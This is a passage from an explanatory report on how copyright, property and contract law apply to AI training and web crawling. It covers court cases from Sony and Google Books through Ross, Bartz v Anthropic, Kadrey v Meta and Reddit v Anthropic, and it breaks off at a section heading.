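| Tape recorders, Germany | 1952–1965 (13 years) | Home taping infringes (1955) | Levy on machines (1965) | Rights holders, through collecting societies |
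| Video recorders, US | 1976–1984 (8 years) | Fair use (1984) | None | No one |
| Book scanning, US | 2005–2015 (10 years) | Fair use (2015) | None | No one under the ruling |

In all three American disputes, judges said the question was one for Congress, but Congress wrote new rules in only one. Leaving a question to the legislature isn't neutral. In 1984 it let Sony keep selling recorders without paying the studios a royalty, and in 2011 it denied Google a deal it wanted.

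The roll makers ended up paying composers even though they had just won in the Supreme Court. Bills to give composers full control had been before Congress since 1906, and paying two cents a roll was better than being shut out by Aeolian. In Germany, both sides had reason to want a deal because GEMA had a right it could hardly enforce and tape recorder manufacturers faced one lawsuit after another. Sony and Google had much less to fear once they had won. Four disputes are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that legislatures create compulsory payments most easily when the companies doing the copying would rather pay than risk something worse. AI companies may be in that position for as long as judges disagree about whether training is legal.

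### When a few companies own the machine

Grundig and Sony sold machines to the public and had no control over what people did with them. The US Supreme Court majority in *Sony* stressed that the company's only contact with Betamax users came when it sold them the machines. An AI company makes the training copies itself, on computers it controls, and usually for profit. The majority also said that commercial copying is presumptively unfair, though the Court softened that presumption in 1994. *Sony* is therefore a much weaker precedent for AI training than it first appears. Google Books is a closer match, because one company copied in bulk for its own service. But the judges allowed that copying partly because the snippets could not replace the books, and a chatbot's answer can often replace a visit to the page.

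The German argument for a levy is also weaker here. Germany turned to a levy because enforcing the author's right would have meant investigating what people did at home. Suing OpenAI or Google doesn't require that, and a court can order a company to disclose what it copied. A ban on unlicensed training would therefore be far easier to enforce than a ban on home taping, at least against large companies.

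Germany's existing levy does not cover company servers. TechCentral.ie (2025) reported in August that the Federal Court of Justice had ruled cloud storage providers owe no levy on private copies their users store, because the German law covers only physical devices and storage media. According to heise online's *Federal Court of Justice*, the judges said that uploading a file and downloading it again can count as a single act of private copying, so a levy on the phone or hard disk may be enough. That reasoning does not apply to AI training, because the company copies for itself. A levy on training would require new legislation.

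The piano roll dispute is more relevant when a few companies dominate. Aeolian stood to gain from strong copyright because it had already signed up the publishers. In the Google Books case, Public Knowledge, which opposed the settlement, welcomed Chin's finding that control over orphan books would "further entrench Google's market power in the online search market". Requiring AI companies to get permission for everything they copy could have a similar effect, since the largest can afford to negotiate with hundreds of publishers and a new company probably can't. A compulsory licence like the 1909 one avoids this by offering everyone the same terms, and India has proposed one for AI training.

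The 1909 licence was easy to administer, however, because manufacturers could count the rolls they made of each song. An AI company can similarly log each page it fetches for retrieval, but no one can trace how much each work contributes to a trained model. A legislature could set a total payment for training, but someone would then have to divide it among copyright owners using rough estimates, much as German collecting societies had to do for music that people taped at home.

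## Three US rulings on AI training: Ross, Anthropic and Meta

Congress has set no payment for AI training, so American judges must decide under fair use whether companies may train on copyrighted works without permission. The first appellate ruling came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research company. In June 2025 two trial judges in San Francisco had sided with Anthropic and Meta on training, but for reasons that are hard to reconcile. None of the three cases was about pages that a crawler copied from the open web.

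### A search engine trained on headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers pay to search. It contains court judgments, which anyone may copy, and headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Westlaw's editors write the headnotes and link each one to the passage it summarises. Three computer science students from Toronto founded Ross, whose tool was designed to answer plain-English legal questions with relevant passages from judgments, without writing any text of its own.

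Ross had about ten million judgments to search, but its software first had to learn which passages answer a question well. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross trained it. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore benefited from both the Westlaw editors' wording and their opinion of which passage mattered. It advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

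The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute to a jury in 2023 but later changed his mind. Bibas (2025) compared the memo questions with the headnotes and the judgments, and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 headnotes. Ross was out of business by then. It had closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*.

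On appeal, Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the judgments to count as original works. American copyright law requires only a "creative spark" of originality. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves found that spark in the editors' decisions about which issue to cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to make each headnote understandable on its own. None of the 2,243 headnotes repeated a judge's exact words, so she did not decide whether one that did would qualify.

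The Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), argues that the court got "merger" wrong. Under this doctrine, which grew out of the bookkeeping case *Baker v Selden*, if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, the words merge with the idea and nobody owns them, because owning the words would in practice mean owning the idea. Headnotes are a plausible example, because Westlaw tells its editors to put accuracy first, generally to follow the court's language, and to stay within 800 characters where possible, which leaves them little choice of wording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the court that any copyright in headnotes was "extraordinarily thin", according to Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing*. But Bibas had picked these 2,243 headnotes because their wording differed clearly from the judgments, so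 there were at least two ways to make each point, though merger can apply even when there are a handful.

### Why Ross lost on fair use

Ross's main argument was that it used headnotes in training but never showed them to anyone. Westlaw displays headnotes to lawyers, while Ross's customers saw only passages from public judgments. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference, but she looked at what the training was for. She called the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law and Ross used them to build a product that does the same.

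This reasoning depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose. Teaching software to recognise a relevant passage is quite different from summarising a judgment for a lawyer. Both companies help people find law, but if the purpose is described that broadly, almost any competitor's copying will have the same purpose as the original. Google Books could be described just as broadly, as helping people find things in books.

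According to Brinsa, the court rejected that comparison because Google's tool could lead a reader to buy a book, while Ross admitted that it wanted to replace Westlaw. The court also distinguished earlier software cases, in which judges had excused copying that was necessary to reach the unprotected parts of a program. Ross could have written its questions from the judgments themselves, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker, and "ease is not a justification for copying".

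Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had complained that Bibas barely explained why Ross's copying differed from the intermediate copying in the Google Books case. The appeals court explained it better. Its point about necessity may also be more useful to AI companies than the result suggests. Ross had a free substitute for the headnotes, whereas a company training a general language model can argue that it has none for modern prose. The company would still struggle to show that it needed any particular page.

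The second factor, the nature of the work, slightly favoured Ross because headnotes are published and largely factual. On the amount taken, Ross said it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That is about 22,400, ten times the 2,243, so the figure must include other headnotes.) Bibas had decided this factor for Ross, but the appeals court reversed him, reasoning that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had no need to take any. The effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Bibas had also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. That harm would matter far more in other cases, since few AI companies compete with one publisher as directly as Ross did.

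Ross tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and one of its employees posed as a solo practitioner when asking about an account. The court said this conduct counted against Ross to the extent that good faith still matters in fair use.

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". This fairly describes the result, since Justice Story, who wrote the 1841 opinion on Washington's letters, would have recognised a rival that took the useful parts of a publication to sell a replacement. The method is less ordinary, because the court gave the training step itself almost no weight. World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no ‘ordinary copyright case’* (2026) suggests that other claimants may reuse this framing. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, hopes they will, and Madigan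 (2026) makes its argument in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. It is unclear what result the court's method would produce for a chatbot that writes code, letters and poems, because such a chatbot has no single purpose to compare with that of a novel.

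The ruling may be overturned. In November Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. Ross has also said it intends to ask the Supreme Court to review the case, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). For now, the decision binds federal trial courts only in the Third Circuit, and most of the large lawsuits against AI companies are in California and New York.

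### The books Anthropic bought and the books it pirated

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. In 2021 and 2022 the company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. Later it bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the downloaded and scanned files in a central library and trained its Claude models on selections from it.

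Judge William Alsup ruled on *Bartz v Anthropic* on 23 June 2025. He treated the training, the scanning and the pirate library as separate uses and weighed the fair use factors for each.

Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative", reasoning that the model learned from books much as an aspiring writer learns by reading, and produced something different from them. The books' expressive nature counted against Anthropic. Anthropic had copied them whole, but Alsup thought this reasonable for the purpose, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. The authors argued that Claude would flood the market with competing works. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that the Copyright Act exists to encourage original works, "not to protect authors against competition". He also refused to count lost fees for training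 licences as market harm.

The scanning was fair use because Anthropic bought the printed books, replaced each paper copy with a digital one, and did not share the files outside the company.

The pirate library was not fair use, and all four factors went against Anthropic. The company could have bought the books, and it planned to keep the files even if it never trained on them. Alsup doubted that a later use, however transformative, could ever excuse downloading a pirated copy of a book that was on sale, and he called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing".

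Under Alsup's distinction, two companies could train the same model on the same novel, and only the one that downloaded it from a pirate site would owe the author anything. The other might have bought a second-hand copy for a few dollars, a sale that earns the author nothing. The distinction therefore protects the book trade much more than it protects writers.

### What $1.5 billion paid for

Alsup let the case proceed on behalf of a large class of copyright owners and planned a trial over the pirate library. Under American law, an owner who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These are normally $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for roughly 480,000 works, and Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval that month.

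| Amount per work | Total for 480,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (statutory minimum) | $360 million |
| $3,125 (settlement, before lawyers' fees) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.4 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72 billion |

The authors got a little over four times the minimum and about 2% of the maximum. Few companies would let a jury choose damages between $360 million and $72 billion, even if the top of the range was very unlikely. The authors also had reasons to settle, since an appeals court might have overturned Alsup's ruling on the pirate library or his decision to let so many owners sue together. They got far more than they would have under Google's failed settlement, which offered at least $60 for each scanned book.

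The $3,125 per book was for the pirated copies, not for training, since Anthropic had already won on that question. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys its books has no reason to pay anything close to that amount.

The settlement also covered far fewer works than the seven million files, because many files were duplicates and the class left out books whose owners had not registered them in time. Those owners received nothing from the settlement but kept any claims they had. The agreement covered Anthropic's past conduct. It did not license future training or release claims over anything Claude writes. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but not the models.

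The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it, so the lawsuit produced a very large payment but left the law almost unchanged. Alsup's reasoning on training, scanning and piracy is one trial judge's opinion, which other judges may follow or ignore.

### Market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and using them to train its Llama models. Like Alsup, Chhabria found that the training was highly transformative, that the nature of the books favoured the authors, and that copying them whole was reasonable for the purpose.

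Chhabria thought the effect on the market was the most important factor, and that the authors had argued it badly. They said Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but tests designed to extract the text had produced no more than 50 words from any book. They also claimed lost licence fees, which Chhabria, like Alsup, rejected as a circular argument. A company owes a licence fee only if its use is not fair, and that is what the court has to decide.

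Chhabria was far more interested in a third argument, which the authors had barely made. A model trained on novels can help people produce endless new ones quickly and cheaply. Even if none of these contains a copied sentence, they may reduce sales of the novels in the training set, an effect called market dilution. Chhabria expected the effect to vary with the type of work. He thought it probably wouldn't stop Agatha Christie's books from selling, but might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought dilution would often defeat fair use, so AI companies would usually have to pay. But the authors had offered no useful evidence of dilution, while Meta had offered evidence that their sales had not suffered, so he ruled for Meta. He stressed that the ruling affected only these thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

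Chhabria also criticised Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, because a child who learns from books will write a few at most, while one person with a language model can produce thousands.

The judges disagree about which kind of harm copyright is supposed to prevent. The statute refers to the effect on the market for "the copyrighted work". Alsup sees a new spy novel that takes nothing from an older one as ordinary competition, which authors have always faced. If authors could object to it, copyright would come close to giving them control over a genre. For Chhabria, it matters that the competition comes from a machine built by copying the older novels. Copyright exists to give people a reason to write, and copying that removes that reason is hard to call fair. Both positions are coherent, and the statute's wording is compatible with either.

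Harm is also hard to prove, because no single book makes much difference to a model. Fair use law partly addresses this, since courts also consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread, so an author can point to the effect of all developers training on all works. She still has to separate sales lost to AI books from sales lost for other reasons, and show that the models would produce worse books if they had been trained only on older works and licensed ones. Nobody had given Chhabria evidence of that kind.

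Chhabria was also more lenient about piracy than Alsup. He treated the downloading as a step towards training, so the transformative purpose of training counted in its favour, though he left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them. The two judges have courtrooms in the same building but could reach different results on the same facts. A company that bought its books but flooded the market with competing works would probably win before Alsup and might lose before Chhabria, while one that pirated its books but did no provable damage to sales would probably lose before Alsup and might win before Chhabria.

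| Factor | Ross: headnotes | Anthropic: training | Anthropic: pirate library | Meta: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use | For | Against | For |
| Nature of the work | Slightly for | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | Against | For | Against | For |
| Effect on the market | Against | For | Against | For, since the authors had no evidence |
| Result | Not fair | Fair | Not fair | Fair |

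In all four columns, the purpose, amount and market factors favor the same side and decide the result. They agree partly because the amount is measured against the purpose, so a judge who thinks a use transformative will usually also think the amount reasonable. Chhabria's view of dilution matters because it would let the market factor go against a company that had won on the purpose factor.

*Ross* did not settle this disagreement, because Ross's tool wrote nothing and so could not flood a market with new works. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) predicted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the treatment of market harm could indicate a lot about the case's effect on other AI cases. In a brief filed for a group including screenwriters, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity even argued that Ross had caused dilution as well as direct substitution. The court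 could rely on direct substitution, a much older idea.

### Two arms of the government, two answers

The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, had supported the dilution argument a few weeks before Chhabria did, in an advance version of a report on AI training published in May 2025. The report concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. It considered research that produces no competing content most likely to qualify, and commercial copying to produce material that competes with the originals least likely, especially if the copies came from illegal sources. The Office admitted that the dilution argument was new but thought the speed and scale of AI output made dilution a serious risk. It rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning. It also thought retrieval was less likely to be transformative than training.

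The Office was cautious about new legislation. It recommended letting the licensing market develop and considering other measures, such as collective licensing, only if the market failed for particular kinds of work. The White House dismissed the head of the Office the day after the report appeared.

The Justice Department took nearly the opposite view of training. On 1 September 2026 it filed a statement of interest in the New York cases against OpenAI, which is how the government gives its opinion in a lawsuit between other parties. The department argued that training language models on copyrighted works is highly transformative and should generally be fair use. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026) mostly agrees with the filing and notes that it separates training from any infringing text a model later produces. This separation makes dilution much harder to argue. If a court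 judges training on its own, and judges outputs only when they copy something, then even a million original AI novels would not count against the developer.

The department also told the court that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). That may be true, but it has little to do with the four factors. The department was asking a judge to weigh the AI industry's interests against those of publishers, which is ordinarily a legislature's job. The filing surprised key government agencies, according to *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026).

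Ross pointed the Third Circuit to the statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports. Four weeks after the filing, the court ruled against Ross. Courts do not have to follow the Justice Department or the Copyright Office.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

The case in which the department filed could settle the most. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the case in Manhattan together with lawsuits by authors and other newspapers. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and co-defendant, asked him in September 2026 to rule that training on books and news is fair use. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use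 Arguments* reports that the news organisations objected in October that the companies' arguments would leave AI developers free to copy entire articles.

Stein had not ruled when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) summarised the case in early November. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. That would come to $8.1 billion at the statutory minimum and nearly $34 billion at the rate in the Anthropic settlement. Damages could be far lower even if the publishers win. American law counts a compilation as one work when a court sets statutory damages, so OpenAI can argue that a day's newspaper counts as one work, however many articles it contains.

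On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs that support its position, and accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". The briefs came from the government, library associations, law professors, technology trade groups, a venture capital firm and two former members of Congress, among others. Several include arguments against the market dilution theory. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not mention any brief for the publishers, or say how many briefs there were in total.

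It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which had asked the day before for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation agrees with OpenAI that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Anyone can reuse Wikipedia's articles for free under a licence that asks for credit, so the foundation is not seeking fees for training. That makes its distinction between the two uses more persuasive than the same argument would be from a newspaper.

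Stein is bound by different precedents from the judges in San Francisco. The appeals court above him decided the Google Books case, which helps OpenAI. But in 1994 the same court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied articles from scientific journals. It counted the publishers' lost licence fees against Texaco because a working system for paying them existed. Publishers have now signed dozens of licensing agreements with AI companies, including OpenAI. The argument about lost fees, which Alsup and Chhabria both rejected, is therefore considerably stronger in New York. Each new deal strengthens it further, which gives AI companies a reason to be careful about signing more.

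Other rulings have dealt with outputs rather than training. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss claims by novelists that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of their books infringe copyright. The following month another Manhattan judge, Colleen McMahon, let news publishers continue their lawsuit against the AI company Cohere, which is partly about summaries that might be close enough to their articles to infringe. Both judges decided only that the claims could go ahead.

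### Where this leaves an open web page

Anthropic and Meta were sued over their use of books, and Ross over material its contractor copied from a subscription database. A web page that anyone can open differs from both in several ways that matter to fair use.

How the company got its copy matters most. Alsup divided books into those Anthropic had paid for and those it had pirated. An open web page belongs in neither group, because the publisher's server sends it free to anyone who requests it. On Alsup's reasoning, this looks more like lawful access than piracy, so a company that trains on such pages is probably in the same position as Anthropic was with its second-hand books. An article that a crawler obtained by tricking a paywall would be closer to the pirated books, as would a novel that someone else had posted illegally on an open site. It is unclear how Alsup would have treated a page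 whose owner had disallowed the crawler in robots.txt, since the case before him didn't involve one.

Many web pages are also factual, which favours the copier slightly, as it did with headnotes. The market factor depends on the page. Dilution could harm a site that explains how to prune roses, because a trained model can write a hundred such guides. Training alone threatens a news report less, since a chatbot still has to fetch someone's article to report recent events.

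Even a website owner with a good claim may find it worthless. The owner of an American work must register it before suing, and can get statutory damages only by registering before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Large publishers routinely do this, but most people who write blogs, forum posts and product reviews don't. They would have to prove their actual losses from the copying, which for a single page are close to nothing. Most of the web therefore can't threaten the statutory damages that led to the payment of $3,125 a book. Courts can't change that by interpreting fair use in owners' favor, because the registration rules are in the statute.

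These rulings give the least guidance on retrieval of web pages, although *Ross* comes closer than the other two. Ross's tool took a question and returned passages, much as an AI search engine does. Its customers saw only public judgments, but Ross still lost because its hidden copying helped it replace the source. A chatbot that fetches the Hungarian story about dolphins and answers from it shows its user text based on the publisher's own article, and may also replace a visit to the publisher's site. The chatbot's company can argue that a summary takes mostly facts, that the user might never have visited the site, and that it links to the source. Stein's ruling will be more useful on those points than these three decisions, if it covers retrieval at all.

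## Whether property and contract law can stop a crawler

A website owner with a weak copyright claim still owns or rents the server and writes the terms of service. Since the late 1990s, American companies have therefore argued that unwanted crawlers trespass on their computers, enter them without authorisation, or break a contract. These claims don't depend on who wrote the pages or whether anyone registered the copyright, so they appeal to platforms such as Reddit, whose users write nearly everything on the site.

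### A crawler at an auction site

*eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (Whyte, 2000) concerned a company that let people search many online auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in Bidder's Edge's database came from eBay, and its crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. The companies tried to agree on a licence, but eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a user searched for something, while Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the whole site and keep its own copy. When the talks failed, eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its requests through other computers.

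The crawler took up very little of eBay's capacity. Bidder's Edge put its share of eBay's requests at no more than 1.11%, and eBay put it at up to 1.53%. eBay claimed a loss of between $45,323 and $61,804 over ten months, but it calculated this by assigning Bidder's Edge a proportional share of its total costs. It did not show that the crawler had caused any extra spending or lost it any customers. eBay compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots checking prices in a competitor's shop. Whyte, the federal trial judge, replied that the comparison would work only if the robots made up less than two percent of the customers and were invisible to the others.

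The judge nevertheless ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. He reasoned that if he let it continue, other companies would crawl eBay too, and together they might slow the site down or crash it. He also thought that Bidder's Edge had no right to use even a small part of eBay's capacity. It made no difference that anyone could visit the site, because eBay had told robots in general, and Bidder's Edge in particular, to stay out.

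Each side warned Judge Whyte that the internet would stop working if he ruled for the other. He doubted both warnings, and admitted that a court was "poorly suited" to balance the exchange of information against the incentive to create it.

### What California counts as harm

Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company to up to 35,000 employee addresses over 21 months. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, the old wrong of interfering with someone's movable property, and won an order banning further messages. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California reversed that decision.

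The majority held that an electronic message is a trespass only if it damages the computer or impairs its working, or threatens to. Hamidi's emails had used a little of Intel's storage and processing power, but Intel had to show "some measurable loss from the use of its computer system". The time its staff spent trying to block the emails didn't count, since otherwise a company could create an injury by paying to prevent one. The majority accepted the *eBay* decision only because Whyte had found a threat to eBay's system from imitators. It rejected his suggestion that any use of another's server is a trespass.

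Richard Epstein, a law professor writing for several industry groups, urged the court to treat servers like land, whose owner can keep out even harmless visitors. He expected most companies to keep allowing access and the rest to negotiate. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of law professors, answered that hundreds of millions of users would then need advance permission from the owner of every server their messages passed through. The majority thought Epstein's rule too rigid. The rule would have given publishers the right to refuse any AI crawler for any reason, but also let shops refuse price comparison sites on the same terms.

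### The same tests on today's traffic

At the end of 2025, AI companies' bots together visited the sites of TollBit's customers roughly 3% as often as people did, so one company's share of traffic was probably close to Bidder's Edge's share. A publisher with these figures could have won under Whyte's reasoning, but would probably lose under *Hamidi* unless it could show that the crawling had slowed its site or was likely to.

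The argument about imitators is also weaker now for such a publisher. Whyte had to guess what would happen if many companies crawled the same site, but many now do, and most sites still work. The number of visits is only a rough measure of load, however, because many of the pages crawlers request take a lot of server capacity to deliver.

The Wikimedia Foundation has a better case, since bots account for 65% of its most expensive traffic. But that figure covers all bots, and a court would want to know what costs the defendant's own crawler added, such as extra servers. If the foundation could prove that OpenAI's agents caused the partial failure of its query service in May 2026, it would have the evidence that Intel lacked, but so far it has only suggested that they may have contributed. Harm is even harder to trace to a defendant when crawlers are disguised, and under *Hamidi* a site can't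 count the money it spends on blocking them as harm.

Large platforms have also struggled to show harm. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites and sells the data and scraping tools. Judge William Alsup dismissed *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* in the US District Court for the Northern District of California in May 2024. X had said that scraping reduced the capacity left for its users, but gave no facts to support this. Alsup noted that a scraper may even put less load on a server than a person does, because it may need only one file from a page, while a browser loads dozens.

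### Pages that anyone can open

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, does not require damage to the server. A company suing under it must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The hard part for a public website is showing that the access was unauthorised.

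In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant in Georgia had not exceeded his authorised access when he looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department's rules forbade the search, but his password gave him access to the records. The Court described the question as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may enter a part of the computer or may not, and his reasons for entering don't matter. On that view, a company with permission to read a page doesn't exceed its authorised access by using the page to train a model.

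The following year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this reasoning to scraping in *hiQ v LinkedIn*. hiQ analysed public LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn ordered it to stop and tried to block it. The judges thought the act probably did not apply, because anyone could open the pages without permission, so LinkedIn had no permission to withdraw. This ruling was preliminary. The trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

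A password does restrict access to a site, but it may still be unclear who accessed it. Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI assistant that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts at their request, and won a court order against Perplexity in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges regarded the assistant as a tool, so the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

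This result depended on how the assistant worked. It sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which returned instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Ordinary crawlers and many chatbots fetch pages directly from a company's own servers, and the judges left open whether the result would be different in that case. They also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with customers. Amazon might therefore have a claim against its customers, though few retailers would want to sue theirs.

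### Terms of service and other people's posts

A contract can forbid conduct that neither harms a server nor bypasses a password, but only if the crawler's operator agreed to it. "Contract law enforces agreements, not one-sided demands," Bright Data told the court in its dispute with X, according to Courthouse News. It argued that X could not create an agreement by linking to its terms at the bottom of a page.

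Meta also sued Bright Data, which had accepted Meta's terms by having Facebook and Instagram accounts. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen read those terms as covering only what people did while using their accounts. Meta lost because it had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped anything while logged in. A company can rewrite its terms to cover logged-out visitors, but it still has to prove that those visitors agreed to them.

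X's terms banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its consent, and applied to anyone who viewed the site. X's problem was that it didn't own the posts. It told users in its terms that "What's yours is yours", and took only a non-exclusive licence, which let it use posts but not stop others from using them. X also sold access to its data.

Alsup held that federal copyright law displaced X's claims over the copying and sale of posts. He relied on conflict preemption, the rule that state law, including contract law, gives way when it obstructs the purposes of an act of Congress, as the law firm Skadden (2024) explains. His argument runs roughly as follows:

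1. The Copyright Act lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it. For most posts on X, that is the user who wrote them.
2. X's ban would give X this power over posts it doesn't own, even when the user is happy for others to copy them.
3. The ban has no exception for fair use, so X could forbid copying that Congress chose to allow.
4. It also covers likes, user names and very short comments, which copyright leaves free for everyone.
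5. Enforcing the ban would therefore upset the balance that Congress struck between what copyright owners control and what they don't.

If X won, Alsup wrote, it would "entrench its own private copyright system". He dismissed the complaint but allowed X to amend it.

One objection to the fourth step, made in a commentary published by JD Supra, is that likes and user names fall outside copyright, so it is not obvious why copyright law should stop people from making contracts about them. Companies routinely sell lists of uncopyrighted facts on condition that the buyer keeps them private. A more general objection is that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agreed to it. Alsup's answer was that X's terms were "ubiquitous". If opening a public page is enough to accept its terms, a contract with every reader has almost the same effect as a copyright.

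Even if Alsup was wrong about preemption, X faced another problem. California law requires a company suing for breach of contract to prove that the breach harmed it, and Alsup found that X had alleged no damage from the unauthorised access, as MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reports.

### Reddit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court on 4 June 2025, accusing it of scraping posts to train Claude. Reddit made five claims under California law, including breach of contract and trespass to chattels, and none under copyright. The lawyer Vivek Jayaram told Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, that copyright claims are harder to prove and that state law gives Reddit more ways to protect its data. Fair use would also not be a defence to a contract claim.

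Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in March 2026. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, federal law displaces a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right asserted is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's rights. Thompson accepted that Reddit's content probably met the first condition, but she found that each of Reddit's claims had an "extra element" that made it different from a copyright claim.

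For the contract claim, this element was Reddit's restriction on scraping for commercial use. For the claim that Anthropic had interfered with Reddit's contracts with its users, it was the privacy those contracts promised users, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). Thompson also relied on allegations that Anthropic had impaired Reddit's servers and misrepresented what it was doing.

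Thompson and Alsup sit in the same federal district, but Thompson asked whether the contract claim had an extra element, while Alsup asked what enforcing the promise would do. Every contract claim involves a promise, so a judge who treats the promise as an extra element will rarely find preemption. Alsup's argument fits Reddit quite well, since Reddit's users also own their posts. But Reddit has privacy commitments to protect, while X's case for restricting access was mostly commercial. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that even section 301 preempted a contract claim by Genius, a lyrics website that had accused Google of copying its transcriptions of songs Genius didn't own.

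Thompson wrote as a finding that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but her order is a weaker precedent than that suggests. She had to resolve any doubt in favour of the state court, and she relied on Reddit's allegations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, notes that Anthropic had not yet had to answer these allegations on the merits, and that its lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". The case is now back in San Francisco Superior Court, where Anthropic can probably still raise preemption as a defence.

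Reddit's trespass claim looks weak because Reddit alleges only about 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots, roughly as many as Bidder's Edge made to eBay in a single day. The contract claim is more promising, partly because Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI and can point to a price that Anthropic didn't pay. If Reddit wins, its users will have no automatic right to a share of the money.

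### Property in news

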